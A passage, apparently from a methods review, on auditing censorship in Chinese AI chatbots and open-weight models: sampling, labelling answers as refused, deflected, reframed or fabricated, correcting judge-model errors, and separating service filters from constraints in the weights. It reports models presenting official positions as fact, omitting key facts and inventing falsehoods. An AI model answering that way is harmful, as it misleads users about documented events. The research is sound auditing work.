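Only developer and publisher predicted similarity both times. The correlations are small, partly because most games in the first sample shared a developer with no other game. The result is still striking, because Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) points out that game companies have to submit their blocklists to regulators, and officials evidently accepted very different lists. Location had no effect, which also counts against the idea that companies supervised by the same local office censor alike, at least for games.

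Knockel and colleagues used the streaming lists to dispute King's theory as well. Some lists contained insults such as "Communist gangsters", which have no obvious link to protest. But the two findings can both be right, because a blocklist records what an app stops automatically in live chat, while King and colleagues measured what finally happened to whole posts, mostly on blogs and forums. Neither pattern necessarily holds for AI developers, whom Chinese law treats as the producers of everything their models write.

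### Using the old overlap as a baseline

The 3 percent of blocklist entries shared by two chat apps can't be meaningfully compared with the much larger overlap in what AI models refuse, so the difference isn't evidence that AI companies are under tighter central control. A blocklist may need hundreds of entries to catch the ways that people write "June Fourth", and two companies can cover the same subject with few entries in common. In an audit of AI models, a single question about Tiananmen takes the place of all those entries.

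MacKinnon's test is a better baseline because every company received the same items. Under the same laws, the hosts deleted anywhere from one item to more than half of them, and two hosts left even the Falun Gong item up. If all the main Chinese models refuse a question, they are more uniform than the blog hosts of 2008. The law could explain that, since no blog host had to pass a test with 31 listed risks and a minimum refusal rate. Shared training text or borrowing, as with GuaGua's list, could also explain it.

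Any measure of overlap also has to allow for how much each company refuses. MacKinnon's strictest host deleted at least 55 items and her most lenient deleted one, so their Jaccard similarity cannot be higher than 1/55, or 2 percent, even if the lenient host agreed with the strict one about the only item it removed. Models that refuse a great deal will overlap by chance. If two models refuse shares p and q of the questions, and their choices are unrelated, the expected similarity is roughly

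pq / (p + q − pq)

This comes to one third for two models that each refuse half the questions, and about 5 percent for two that each refuse a tenth. An overlap of 35 percent would therefore be unremarkable in the first pair but strong evidence of a common cause in the second. The formula's figure is easy to exceed, though, because some questions are more sensitive than others for everybody. Comparison with models from outside China helps show how much of the overlap comes from caution that all developers share.

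### From posts to answers

King and colleagues collected posts that people had written independently of the study, so they could measure the share that censors deleted, which was about 13 percent. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable collection of the questions people ask its chatbot, so an outside auditor can estimate how often a model refuses a given question, but not what share of real conversations end in refusal.

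*Censorship Chokepoints*, a 2025 survey, cites a scheme that sorts censorship by whether it takes place on the user's device, in the network or on a server. Censorship can also take place in a model's parameters, which contain no readable blocklist for an auditor to extract, even when anyone can download them.

A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, unlike a deleted blog post, which usually stayed deleted. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent each query five times to each of five Chinese chatbots. The services blocked users' inputs extremely consistently across attempts, but blocked the chatbots' outputs much less consistently. Five attempts can still miss a block. If a service blocks a question one time in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the five attempts will be blocked (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

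Repetition cannot make up for a short list of questions. Suppose an auditor draws m questions at random from a larger pool and asks each one k times. The variance of the estimated refusal rate is then

(B + W/k) / m

where B measures how much the probability of refusal differs between questions and W measures how much the answers to a single question vary. If a model always refuses half of the questions and always answers the rest, W is zero and B is 0.25. With 80 questions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points however often the auditor repeats them. If instead the model treats every question like a coin toss, B is zero and W is 0.25, and five attempts at each question cut the margin from 11 points to about 5.

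The date of a test also affects what it finds. The streaming app YY added the titles of Christian songs to its blocklist on 23 April 2015 and removed them on 30 April. A researcher who tested the app in May would have missed this. Citizen Lab kept collecting lists from three streaming apps until October 2016, by which time it had 19,464 keywords, according to the Open Technology Fund. Auditors of a chatbot service also need to keep testing over a long period, whereas a downloaded model will not change.

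### Choosing the questions

The margin of error above assumes a random sample from a larger pool, but audits rarely use one. Someone chooses the questions, and that choice can determine the result. MacKinnon posted only one item about Falun Gong and one about Tiananmen, because bloggers already expected hosts to remove those and she wanted to learn about ordinary current affairs. If she had posted only the four items that Radio Free Asia singled out, the hosts would have made 43 deletions out of a possible 60, and the average host would have appeared to censor 72 percent of political content.

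One remedy is to take questions from independent records of past censorship, such as deleted posts or extracted blocklists. Pan and Xu drew on such records for their 145 questions. Using these records prevents the auditor from choosing questions because a particular model is known to refuse them, and any refusals are direct evidence of whether models follow the state's earlier priorities.

These records have their own biases. They are old, and they cover only the platforms that researchers managed to study. King's 2011 data leave out posts that sites blocked before publication. In the streaming data, one list from YY, a karaoke-streaming company, holds about three-quarters of all the keywords, and thousands of entries are web addresses, many of them for pornography or scams. A random sample of the keywords would therefore mostly reflect that company's concerns in 2015.

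Expert lists are more current. Ablove and colleagues worked with three specialists on Chinese information controls to write 80 queries, each in English and in both forms of written Chinese. They wanted to trigger the blocking so that they could study how it worked, and a list of likely triggers is ideal for that. It would be a poor basis for estimating how much a chatbot censors overall, because the experts chose queries that were likely to be blocked. Experts can also misjudge what censors care about. King and colleagues consulted China specialists when they graded topics by sensitivity, but the high-sensitivity group was censored only slightly more than the others. The censored topics also included salt, which nobody would have listed as sensitive.

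Software can search for refused topics without starting from a list. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to name subjects it might avoid, tested each one with several requests, and used the confirmed refusals as starting points for the next round. They checked the method on Tulu 3, a model whose developers have published its refusal training data. The search recovered 30 of the 36 topics in that data, or 83 percent, while asking the model for a list recovered 77 percent.

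The advantage was much clearer on a version of DeepSeek's R1. When the researchers asked it directly, it listed illegal activities and similar subjects but not the Chinese political topics that the search then uncovered. The models they examined had similar refusals for illegal activities but very different ones for politics.

The search began with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and followed the model's own associations from there, so it could easily miss a subject that looks harmless, as salt did. On Tulu 3 it failed to find some refusals of innocuous requests, such as asking the model to share a dream. It detects refusals but not reframing, and it needs more control over the model's output than most commercial services offer. Rager and colleagues also note that it cannot reveal whether a developer intended a refusal. Companies are hard to compare because each model produces a different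 list. The auditor can pool the lists and test every model on every topic, but the models that refuse most will have contributed most of the topics.

Rager and colleagues also searched R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The search found ten groups of refused topics, many of them political, but only in a copy compressed to reduce running costs. The uncompressed model refused none of them. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but given customers the compressed one, a problem it had fixed by April 2025. Perplexity's original questions might also have exposed the problem if the company had tested the compressed model.

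## Scoring answers as refused, deflected, slanted or false

An auditor with thousands of replies has to label each one before counting the results. Recent studies use more labels because a count of refusals alone misses reframing. The table lists refusal, deflection, reframing, omission and fabrication, with examples from Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues, and Reporters Without Borders.

| Label | What the answer does | Example |
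|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Openly declines the request | ChatGLM apologised that it could "only provide objective information" |
| Deflection | Withholds what the user asked for without openly declining | Asked why Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek wrote about China's independent judiciary |
| Reframing | Engages with the question but presents the official position as fact | Qwen3.5-9B described a photograph of a detention facility as a "training center" |
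| Omission | Leaves out a fact that a faithful answer needs | GLM-4.6V-Flash described the Tank Man photograph without the date or the event |
| Fabrication | States something false in place of the facts | A Chinese model called the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo "a Japanese scientist" |

One answer can fit several labels. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and reframed censorship by writing that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Yang and colleagues therefore ask separate yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether the model declined, whether it conveyed the expected facts and whether it advanced the official narrative. If a model starts to refuse less and reframe more, auditors can see both changes.

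Studies also use the same word for different things. For Yang and colleagues, "deflection" means pointing to other countries' faults or inventing a false balance, which is closer to reframing as defined here. Pan and Xu use "refutation" for replies that dispute the question, as when a model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng replied that no official information in China described him that way. Liu and colleagues count outright refusals and deflections separately, which allowed them to detect a higher rate of deflection in Chinese. A block by outside software needs its own label because it may reveal nothing about the model's answer.

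### Keyword rules, human coders and model judges

Pan and Xu identified refusals with the method that takes the least work, a phrase search. Human annotators first picked out typical phrases from the output, such as the Chinese for "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". A program then searched for those phrases and applied a 100-character limit, so that a long answer containing an apology would not count. The resulting labels agreed with human and model evaluations more than 90 percent of the time, and anyone can rerun the rule and get the same labels. However, the rule cannot distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge, because "I do not know" can appear in both cases.

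Keyword searches can detect refusals because refusals tend to use stock phrases, but reframed answers have no typical phrase to search for. In Yang and colleagues' data, a keyword rule for refusals found 73 percent of refusals but under 5 percent of reframed answers. Even combining three detectors based on wording and length missed more than four-fifths of the reframed answers.

People can recognise reframing, but they don't always agree on which answers contain it. Yang and colleagues had three experts, all native Chinese speakers, label the same 200 answers. To judge slant, the experts could ask whether official state media would need to edit the answer. Any two experts agreed 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 65 percent of the time on whether it advanced the official narrative.

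Some of that agreement is luck. Researchers usually allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts labelled about 5 percent of answers as refusals. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 90 percent of the time (0.052² + 0.948²). Observed agreement was 0.973, so kappa for refusal is (0.973 − 0.901) / (1 − 0.901), or about 0.73. The experts labelled about 31 percent of answers as slanted, which makes chance agreement 57 percent and kappa only about 0.19. Yang and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives higher values than kappa when one label is rare, and their AC1 for slant is 0.39. Rarity is a good reason to use AC1 for refusals, but slant was not rare in this sample, and the experts often disagreed about it by either measure.

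Agreement can be much higher. *Analysis of LLM Bias* by Huang, Lin and colleagues, a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with ChatGPT, used a model to score propaganda. According to Yang and colleagues, the study validated this scoring at a kappa of 0.81 to 0.91. High agreement shows that the coders applied a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be a poor one.

Large audits now mostly use language models as judges. Yang and colleagues gave all 21,708 answers to Claude Opus 4.7 and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same instructions, and required each judge to quote the words that supported its decision. In the sample of 200, a majority of the experts found 41 answers slanted. Claude flagged 18 of these plus three others, and GPT-5.5 flagged 19 plus one other. Both judges raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the slanted answers. The experts could see where the two judges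 had disagreed, so their labels were not a completely independent check.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often a classifier errs, simple algebra can correct the rate it reports. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real refusals that the classifier catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true refusal rate is π, the observed rate p combines the refusals it catches with its false alarms:

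p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed refusal rate of 36 percent, about what Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, is corrected to (0.36 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 36.5 percent. The correction is small because the classifier's errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 answers, it misses about 36 refusals and wrongly flags about 32 other answers.

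The correction reduces an observed rate of 6 percent to 0.01 / 0.85, or 1.2 percent. About 49 of the 60 answers flagged in every 1,000 are false alarms. The correction also raises the ratio of the first model's refusal rate to the second's from six to about 31. Pan and Xu's own rule must have had a specificity well above 0.95, because it found no refusals from GPT-4o.

The correction is unreliable when the classifier does little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected estimate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It also can't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case among customer-transaction agents, where only independent human labels could reveal the true rate.

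Claude labelled 10.9 percent of Yang and colleagues' answers as slanted. Correcting for the error rates from the 200-answer sample roughly doubles this to 21 percent. Because the sensitivity estimate is based on only 41 answers, anything from about 16 to 32 percent is plausible. The same correction raises GPT-5.5's figure from 13 to 27 percent.

### How a judge's own leaning can enter

The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers. In the expert sample, Claude missed 17 of 35 slanted answers from Chinese models and all six from models made elsewhere. GPT-5.5 missed 19 of the 35 and three of the six. Six answers are too few to establish that Claude misses slanted answers more often when they come from Western models, but its errors have a large effect on the main comparison. Chinese models produced slanted answers 3.2 times as often as the others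 by Claude's labels, but 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's labels and by the experts'. Yang and colleagues treat Claude's figure as an upper limit.

They also argue that a judge's misses largely cancel out of odds ratios, which compare the odds of slant in two groups. This holds if slant is rare and the judge misses the same share of slanted answers in both groups. The second condition looks doubtful when comparing Chinese models with others. It is more plausible when comparing Chinese and English prompts to the same models, but nobody has confirmed it in either case.

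Auditors can use models from different countries as judges. The *Cross-Model Audit*, an online extension of the state media study by Waight and colleagues, uses both the American GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese DeepSeek V3.2. In the original study, according to the project's *Model Audit*, GPT-4o judged GPT models and Claude Opus judged Claude models, so a judge could miss tendencies it shared with the models it scored. Agreement between judges is still weak evidence of neutrality, since the judges may have been trained on similar text. Yang and colleagues' two American judges missed almost the same share of slanted answers overall.

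### Why 14,500 answers may be worth about 180

Pan and Xu asked 145 questions up to 100 times each, which gives as many as 14,500 answers per model. Since repetition cannot make up for a short list of questions, they may be worth far fewer independent answers. How many depends on the within-question correlation, ρ. It is 0 if repeated answers to one question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if each question always gets the same outcome. For m questions asked k times each, the equivalent number of independent answers is

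n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.8, a value assumed for illustration, the 14,500 answers carry as much information as about 181 independent ones (14,500 / 80.2). The margin of error around a refusal rate of 36 percent is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if all the answers were independent. Asking each question 10 times instead of 100 would have given the equivalent of 177 independent answers, so the other 90 rounds add the equivalent of four.

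This matters if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about Chinese politics in general. If the auditor is interested only in those 145 questions, repetition makes the estimate more precise. Two models that receive the same questions are also easier to compare than the 7-point margin suggests, because a very sensitive question tends to raise both refusal rates. But Pan and Xu put all the questions to a model within each conversation, in random order, so one refusal could have influenced the next. The formula does not account for this second source of correlation.

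For a claim about Chinese models as a group, the number of models matters more than the number of answers. Yang and colleagues tested seven Chinese models and two others. There are only 36 ways to pick two models out of nine, so even if the two non-Chinese models had the lowest rates, a two-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 2/36, or 0.056. This minimum is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and using more photographs would not lower it.

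An auditor can account for both classifier error and repeated questions by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, resamples those papers at random 10,000 times, redraws the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculates the corrected rate. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. An audit of political answers would resample questions instead of papers.

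### Three studies from 2026 that score more than refusal

Yang and colleagues showed each of nine small open-weight models 200 photographs, with prompts in Chinese and English, three times each. In further tests they altered famous pictures, or named a subject in words without showing it. By Claude's uncorrected labels, 4.1 percent of all answers were refusals and 10.9 percent were slanted. Slanted answers were more common in Chinese than in English (16.0 against 5.9 percent) and more common from Chinese models than from the others (12.9 against 4.0 percent).

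Answers were slanted 36.5 percent of the time when the prompt named a subject and 9.8 percent when it showed a picture. The lower rate for pictures may partly reflect models failing to recognise the people in them, since a model can't slant its answer about someone it doesn't recognise. Recognition could also explain why a bare silhouette of a 1989 hunger strike drew slanted answers in 9 of 54 attempts, while the silhouette of a cat drew none.

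The gap between Chinese and other models was 12.5 percentage points on sensitive pictures and 3.2 on less-sensitive ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. GPT-5.5's labels showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two gaps was half as large and not statistically significant.

The most striking result concerns four generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Slanted answers |
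|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals roughly halved, while slanted answers rose almost sevenfold. But the later models are slightly larger, the last has a different architecture, and their typical answers are about four times as long as the first model's, which leaves more room for slant. The later models may also recognise more of the pictures. The table therefore shows that behaviour changed, but not that Alibaba decided to replace refusals with reframing.

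The German company Aleph Alpha published a text benchmark on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the benchmark contains 967 hand-picked questions on topics that are sensitive in China, and Aleph Alpha's scoring system classified each answer as balanced, party line, evasive or refused. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70 percent, and the French model Mistral Small did so for 92 percent.

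DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so it could not have scored much above 33 percent even if all its other answers had been balanced. Because a low score can result from either refusals or propaganda, the breakdown by category is more useful than the overall score. The 22-point gap between Claude and Mistral also shows that models can score quite differently for reasons other than Chinese law.

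The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results. It sells what it calls sovereign AI to companies and governments, and has promoted one of its partnerships as a step towards "European alternatives" to the dominant cloud companies (Aleph Alpha, 2025). Jarvis AI notes this interest but adds that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

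Vals AI, which sells evaluations of AI models, published Ozerov's study in October. He put hundreds of open-ended questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately, and placed each model on a scale of "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. The Chinese and American models overlap on this scale, with the American models Laguna S 2.1 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning ranking as more pro-China than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

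A model's place on this scale can depend heavily on how refusals are scored. Readers of the study can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of questions and criticises China in the other 40 percent. Its score is −0.4 if refusals count as 0, +0.2 if they count as +1, and −1 if they are left out. Depending on the choice, the model could rank as the most critical of China in the study or as mildly pro-China.

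When Ozerov made models answer only yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer they were expected to give. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced their slant. A test made up only of political questions would miss some slant that appeared in routine work, where models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

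### Who decides what a balanced answer is

Ozerov's definition, which states its standpoint openly, counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority on a question of values, or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Read literally, this definition counts an accurate answer as pro-China whenever the official position is accurate. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by flagging an answer only if its framing favoured the official narrative over the documented record. But they also told the judges that an answer containing the facts could still be slanted, so the verdict depends heavily on how the judge assesses emphasis.

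Other auditors compare a model's answers with those of other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China depart from those of mostly Western models, and notes that Eastern baselines could have given different results. A smaller audit on the forum LessWrong, *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, uses a Mistral model as its "unbiased" control. An auditor who used the Chinese model Qwen as the control could instead find Mistral biased.

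*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) scores models by the Chinese state's standard, with human experts correcting the judge. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave no instructions for manipulating public opinion but analysed, for academic and defensive purposes, how such manipulation works. An expert decided that this answer was not a refusal. Even refusal, the simplest label, can depend on what the coder thinks the user was entitled to.

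Lim and Röttger (2026) test models with 36,000 prompts that ask them to write about 60 political issues. The issues come from both the United States and China, which reduces one source of bias by keeping one country's controversies from dominating the test, but it does not settle which position on any issue is fair.

A stronger reply to the charge of Western bias is that many of the questions have factual answers. Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist and was arrested, which an auditor can check without deciding whether the arrest was just. Their accuracy labels agreed with human judgments 83 percent of the time. *InfoOps Bench* includes 50 claims that are critical of China but supported by mainstream reporting and human rights documentation. One is that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests.

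Scoring answers against documents can also mislead. In Yang and colleagues' study, the non-Chinese models failed to give a complete and correct account 89 percent of the time, mostly because they left things out, while the Chinese models failed 83 percent of the time. That measure alone would make the non-Chinese models look more censored. The kind of failure is more informative. Among answers that failed the check, 57 percent of the slanted ones fabricated or relabelled facts, compared with 13 percent of the rest.

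Someone also has to choose which facts an answer must contain. Documents can establish that the army used force in June 1989, but they can't determine how much of a short biography of Deng Xiaoping should be about it.

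## Telling filters around a model from constraints inside it

On 17 November 2026 a tester asked DeepSeek's chatbot, in Spanish, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. According to AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), the chatbot found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them. It noted that the Cyberspace Administration targets the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. Then all of this disappeared from the screen, as the answer about Taiwan had in DW's test. An auditor who saved only the final screen would record that the model refused, although it had begun to answer.

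### Where a question can stop

Software around a model can stop a question at four points: when the user submits it, during a web search, while the model is writing, and when the browser displays the answer. Ablove and colleagues looked for all four in Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, their program typed 80 expert-written queries into the services' websites in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. It submitted each version five times to each service, always in a new chat with web search on, for a total of 6,000 attempts. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service to compare what the server sent with what the screen showed.

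An input filter acts before any search or answer begins. When Qwen's filter blocked a question, the server returned an error that listed the stage as "input". DeepSeek and Kimi opened the connection as usual, then immediately closed it with a content-filter notice. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers inferred a block when a pop-up suggested changing the subject and no answer had started.

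Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after the search results had reached the browser but before the first word of an answer. These made up almost a third of Kimi's blocks, and an audit with search turned off would miss them. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 22 percent of the time when it completed a search and 88 percent when it skipped one. The search may not have caused this difference, since DeepSeek may have searched mostly when the questions were more sensitive.

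The server sends an answer in small pieces as it is generated, and a filter can cut it off partway. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen wrote that it was Xi Jinping before a content warning replaced the answer. When DeepSeek or Qwen stopped an answer, the browser had usually already received almost as much text as a complete answer contains. Baidu-Chat sent whole answers, but the page displayed only part of them, sometimes a word or two. The study counts both cases as output blocking.

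When the model itself refuses, the refusal is sent like any other answer, and generation ends normally without a filter notice. Ablove and colleagues list 57 such refusals, 36 of them from DeepSeek. On DeepSeek's website, an input block looks much like a refusal by the model, and an observer can distinguish them only by inspecting the network traffic. Even the traffic can be misleading, because it contains only what the company sends. If a server replaced the model's answer with a stock apology before sending anything, and marked it as a normal reply, an outsider would attribute the apology to the model.

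### How much the five services blocked

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Blocks in 1,200 attempts | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | 504 (42%) | Output, 79% of blocks |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | 384 (32%) | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | 230 (19%) | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | About 223 (19%) | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | At most 70 (6%) | Input, 89% |

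Counting a query as blocked if it failed at least once in five attempts makes an erratic filter seem stricter than it is. DeepSeek blocked 26 more queries than Qwen by that count, but the two services stopped almost the same number of attempts. Qwen's input filter accounts for much of this, because it blocked the same 33 queries on all five attempts.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao likewise blocked a query at the input stage in all five runs or in none. By contrast, counting each service separately, 349 queries led to an output block at least once, but only 29 (8 percent) did so in every run. An input filter checks the same words each time, but the model writes a new answer for each run, and only some answers contain something the output filter rejects. If 60 percent of a question's answers set off the filter, all five runs will be blocked only 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). DeepSeek blocked its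 answers about China's leader more reliably, in at least four of five runs in each language, presumably because a correct answer has to name Xi.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same input queries in simplified and traditional Chinese, but largely different ones in English. This suggests that the filters depend on wording, since a filter based on meaning should treat a question and its translation alike. For example, Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, but the service usually answered the same two questions when they were asked in Chinese.

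Doubao's low figure does not make it the most open service, because the study counted blocks by software outside the model. If a model gives the official account on its own, a filter has nothing to block. In one run Qwen described the removal of China's foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it mentioned the official report and an alleged affair, but none of the five counts as a block. The researchers also found the same pattern of input blocking on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but did not test from mainland China, where a service could behave differently.

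DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes part of the company's filter. Software compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety rules to another model, DeepSeek-V3, whose assessment determines whether the service retracts the exchange. One of the rules requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. The rule names no country, but it is unusually direct evidence that a developer wrote legal compliance into a filter. Using a language model as the reviewer may also help explain the irregular output blocks, because it can judge similar answers differently.

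DeepSeek measured the filter's effect with 1,120 test questions. R1 alone refused 5.6 percent of them, and R1 with the filter refused 27.3 percent, so about four-fifths of the refusals on the full service came from the filter. The questions concerned discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. There was no category for Chinese politics, where the proportions could be quite different.

### The same model in four places

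Auditors can detect a filter from traffic, but they can't tell from traffic alone what the model would do without it. To find out, they compare the same model across deployments where different parties control the software around it. That software includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator adds before the user's message.

| Deployment | What can affect the answer besides the weights | What the comparison can show |
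|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | System prompt, web search and all the developer's filters | What ordinary users experience |
| Developer's API | Any filters on the API | If only the app refuses, the cause is probably in the app |
| Another company's servers | That company's system prompt, filters and changes to the model | If the refusal persists, the developer's filters are probably not needed to produce it |
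| Local copy | Only the settings the auditor chooses | A refusal comes from the weights under those settings |

If a local copy refuses, a company's filter can't be the cause. If the local copy answers and the app refuses, a filter is the likely reason, but the app may be running a newer version of the model or a system prompt that tells it to avoid politics. If both refuse, the app may still have a filter that makes no visible difference. Outsiders can't run closed models locally, so they can only compare the app with the developer's API. Lin concludes that, for these models, outsiders cannot observe where the weights' influence ends and the filter's begins.

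Requests sent through an API can still be filtered, as Kimi's content-filter errors in *InfoOps Bench* showed. The developer's filter may also remain in place when requests go through an intermediary. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered Taiwan's sovereignty, tested Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various model providers. Sensitive prompts still produced errors with status code 400, the same code that Qwen's website returned for blocked inputs in March 2025. The code can mean any faulty request, but errors that appear only for sensitive prompts point to a filter further along the route.

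Many companies may host the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) counted 29 providers on one Chinese marketplace, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1. Each provider could choose its own settings, so an auditor has to name the provider as well as the model.

For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, used OpenRouter to ask four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, even when the question was about somewhere like Estonia. Official framing therefore reaches people who never use the Chinese apps. But CEIAS warns that OpenRouter's providers may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of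 the models, so the result doesn't establish that the weights are the source of the official messaging.

Services outside China can also behave differently from their underlying weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports a test of Meta's chatbot, which is built on the open-weight model Llama 4, using 50 questions on sensitive subjects about Meta. The chatbot's answers differed markedly from those of other models, but the open Llama 4's answers did not.

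### Two results on DeepSeek-R1

The best evidence that a political constraint can be in a model's weights comes from *R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). They defined 96 sensitive categories, using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. An existing set of prompts about the Communist Party had turned out to be full of requests that most models decline, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused 83 percent of them. To avoid this problem, they discarded any question that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept about 10,030 in English that the released R1 censored.

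R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it censored a question, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. In 97 percent of cases the reply was a positive statement about China, and in the other 3 percent an open refusal. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category, because questions selected for being censored would overstate how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90 percent in 86 of them. The lowest rate, for the Great Leap Forward, was 67 percent. A constraint in the weights can therefore censor almost as consistently as an input filter, so an auditor can't tell them apart by consistency alone.

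R1 did not censor when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate English versions of deleted articles. A filter for sensitive words would probably have stopped many of these requests, which is another sign that the constraint was in the model. R1 also censored translations of the original questions at different rates depending on the language: nearly 100 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

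The team put the same 10,030 questions to two other models. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's Azure servers, censored 13 percent of them. This comparison exaggerates the gap between V3 and R1 because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's failures. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions when run locally, but its official website was much stricter. This suggests that the constraint is mostly outside the weights, though a count of clear refusals could miss answers that reframed the question.

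*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, published by a second research team in June 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about R1. It compares R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and two judge models scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 10 (full censorship). R1 on DeepSeek's service typically scored six or seven points above the other models, while the AWS copy scored about the same as them. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable.

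A change of version is unlikely to explain the conflict. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) reported the AWS result in May 2025, the same month as *R1dacted*. DeepSeek's revised R1, numbered 0528 for 28 May, came too late to have affected the original finding. But neither team shows that the AWS copy had exactly the same weights as the one Naseh and colleagues tested. A host can compress or retrain a model, and compression changed the political behaviour of Perplexity's version of R1.

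Differences between the questions don't seem to explain it either. Both teams used direct questions written by OpenAI models, and those in the AWS study were sensitive enough to produce a large effect on DeepSeek's own service. If the weights produced censored answers to more than 90 percent of such questions in most categories, they should have done so for at least some of the 100.

The choice of measure explains more. Naseh and colleagues counted censored answers, whereas the judge scores in the AWS study are medians of how far each answer departed from those of other models. If the AWS copy had censored its answers to 40 of the 100 questions and answered the other 60 normally, its median departure would still be about zero. The judge scores are therefore compatible with a good deal of censorship, as long as it affected fewer than half the answers.

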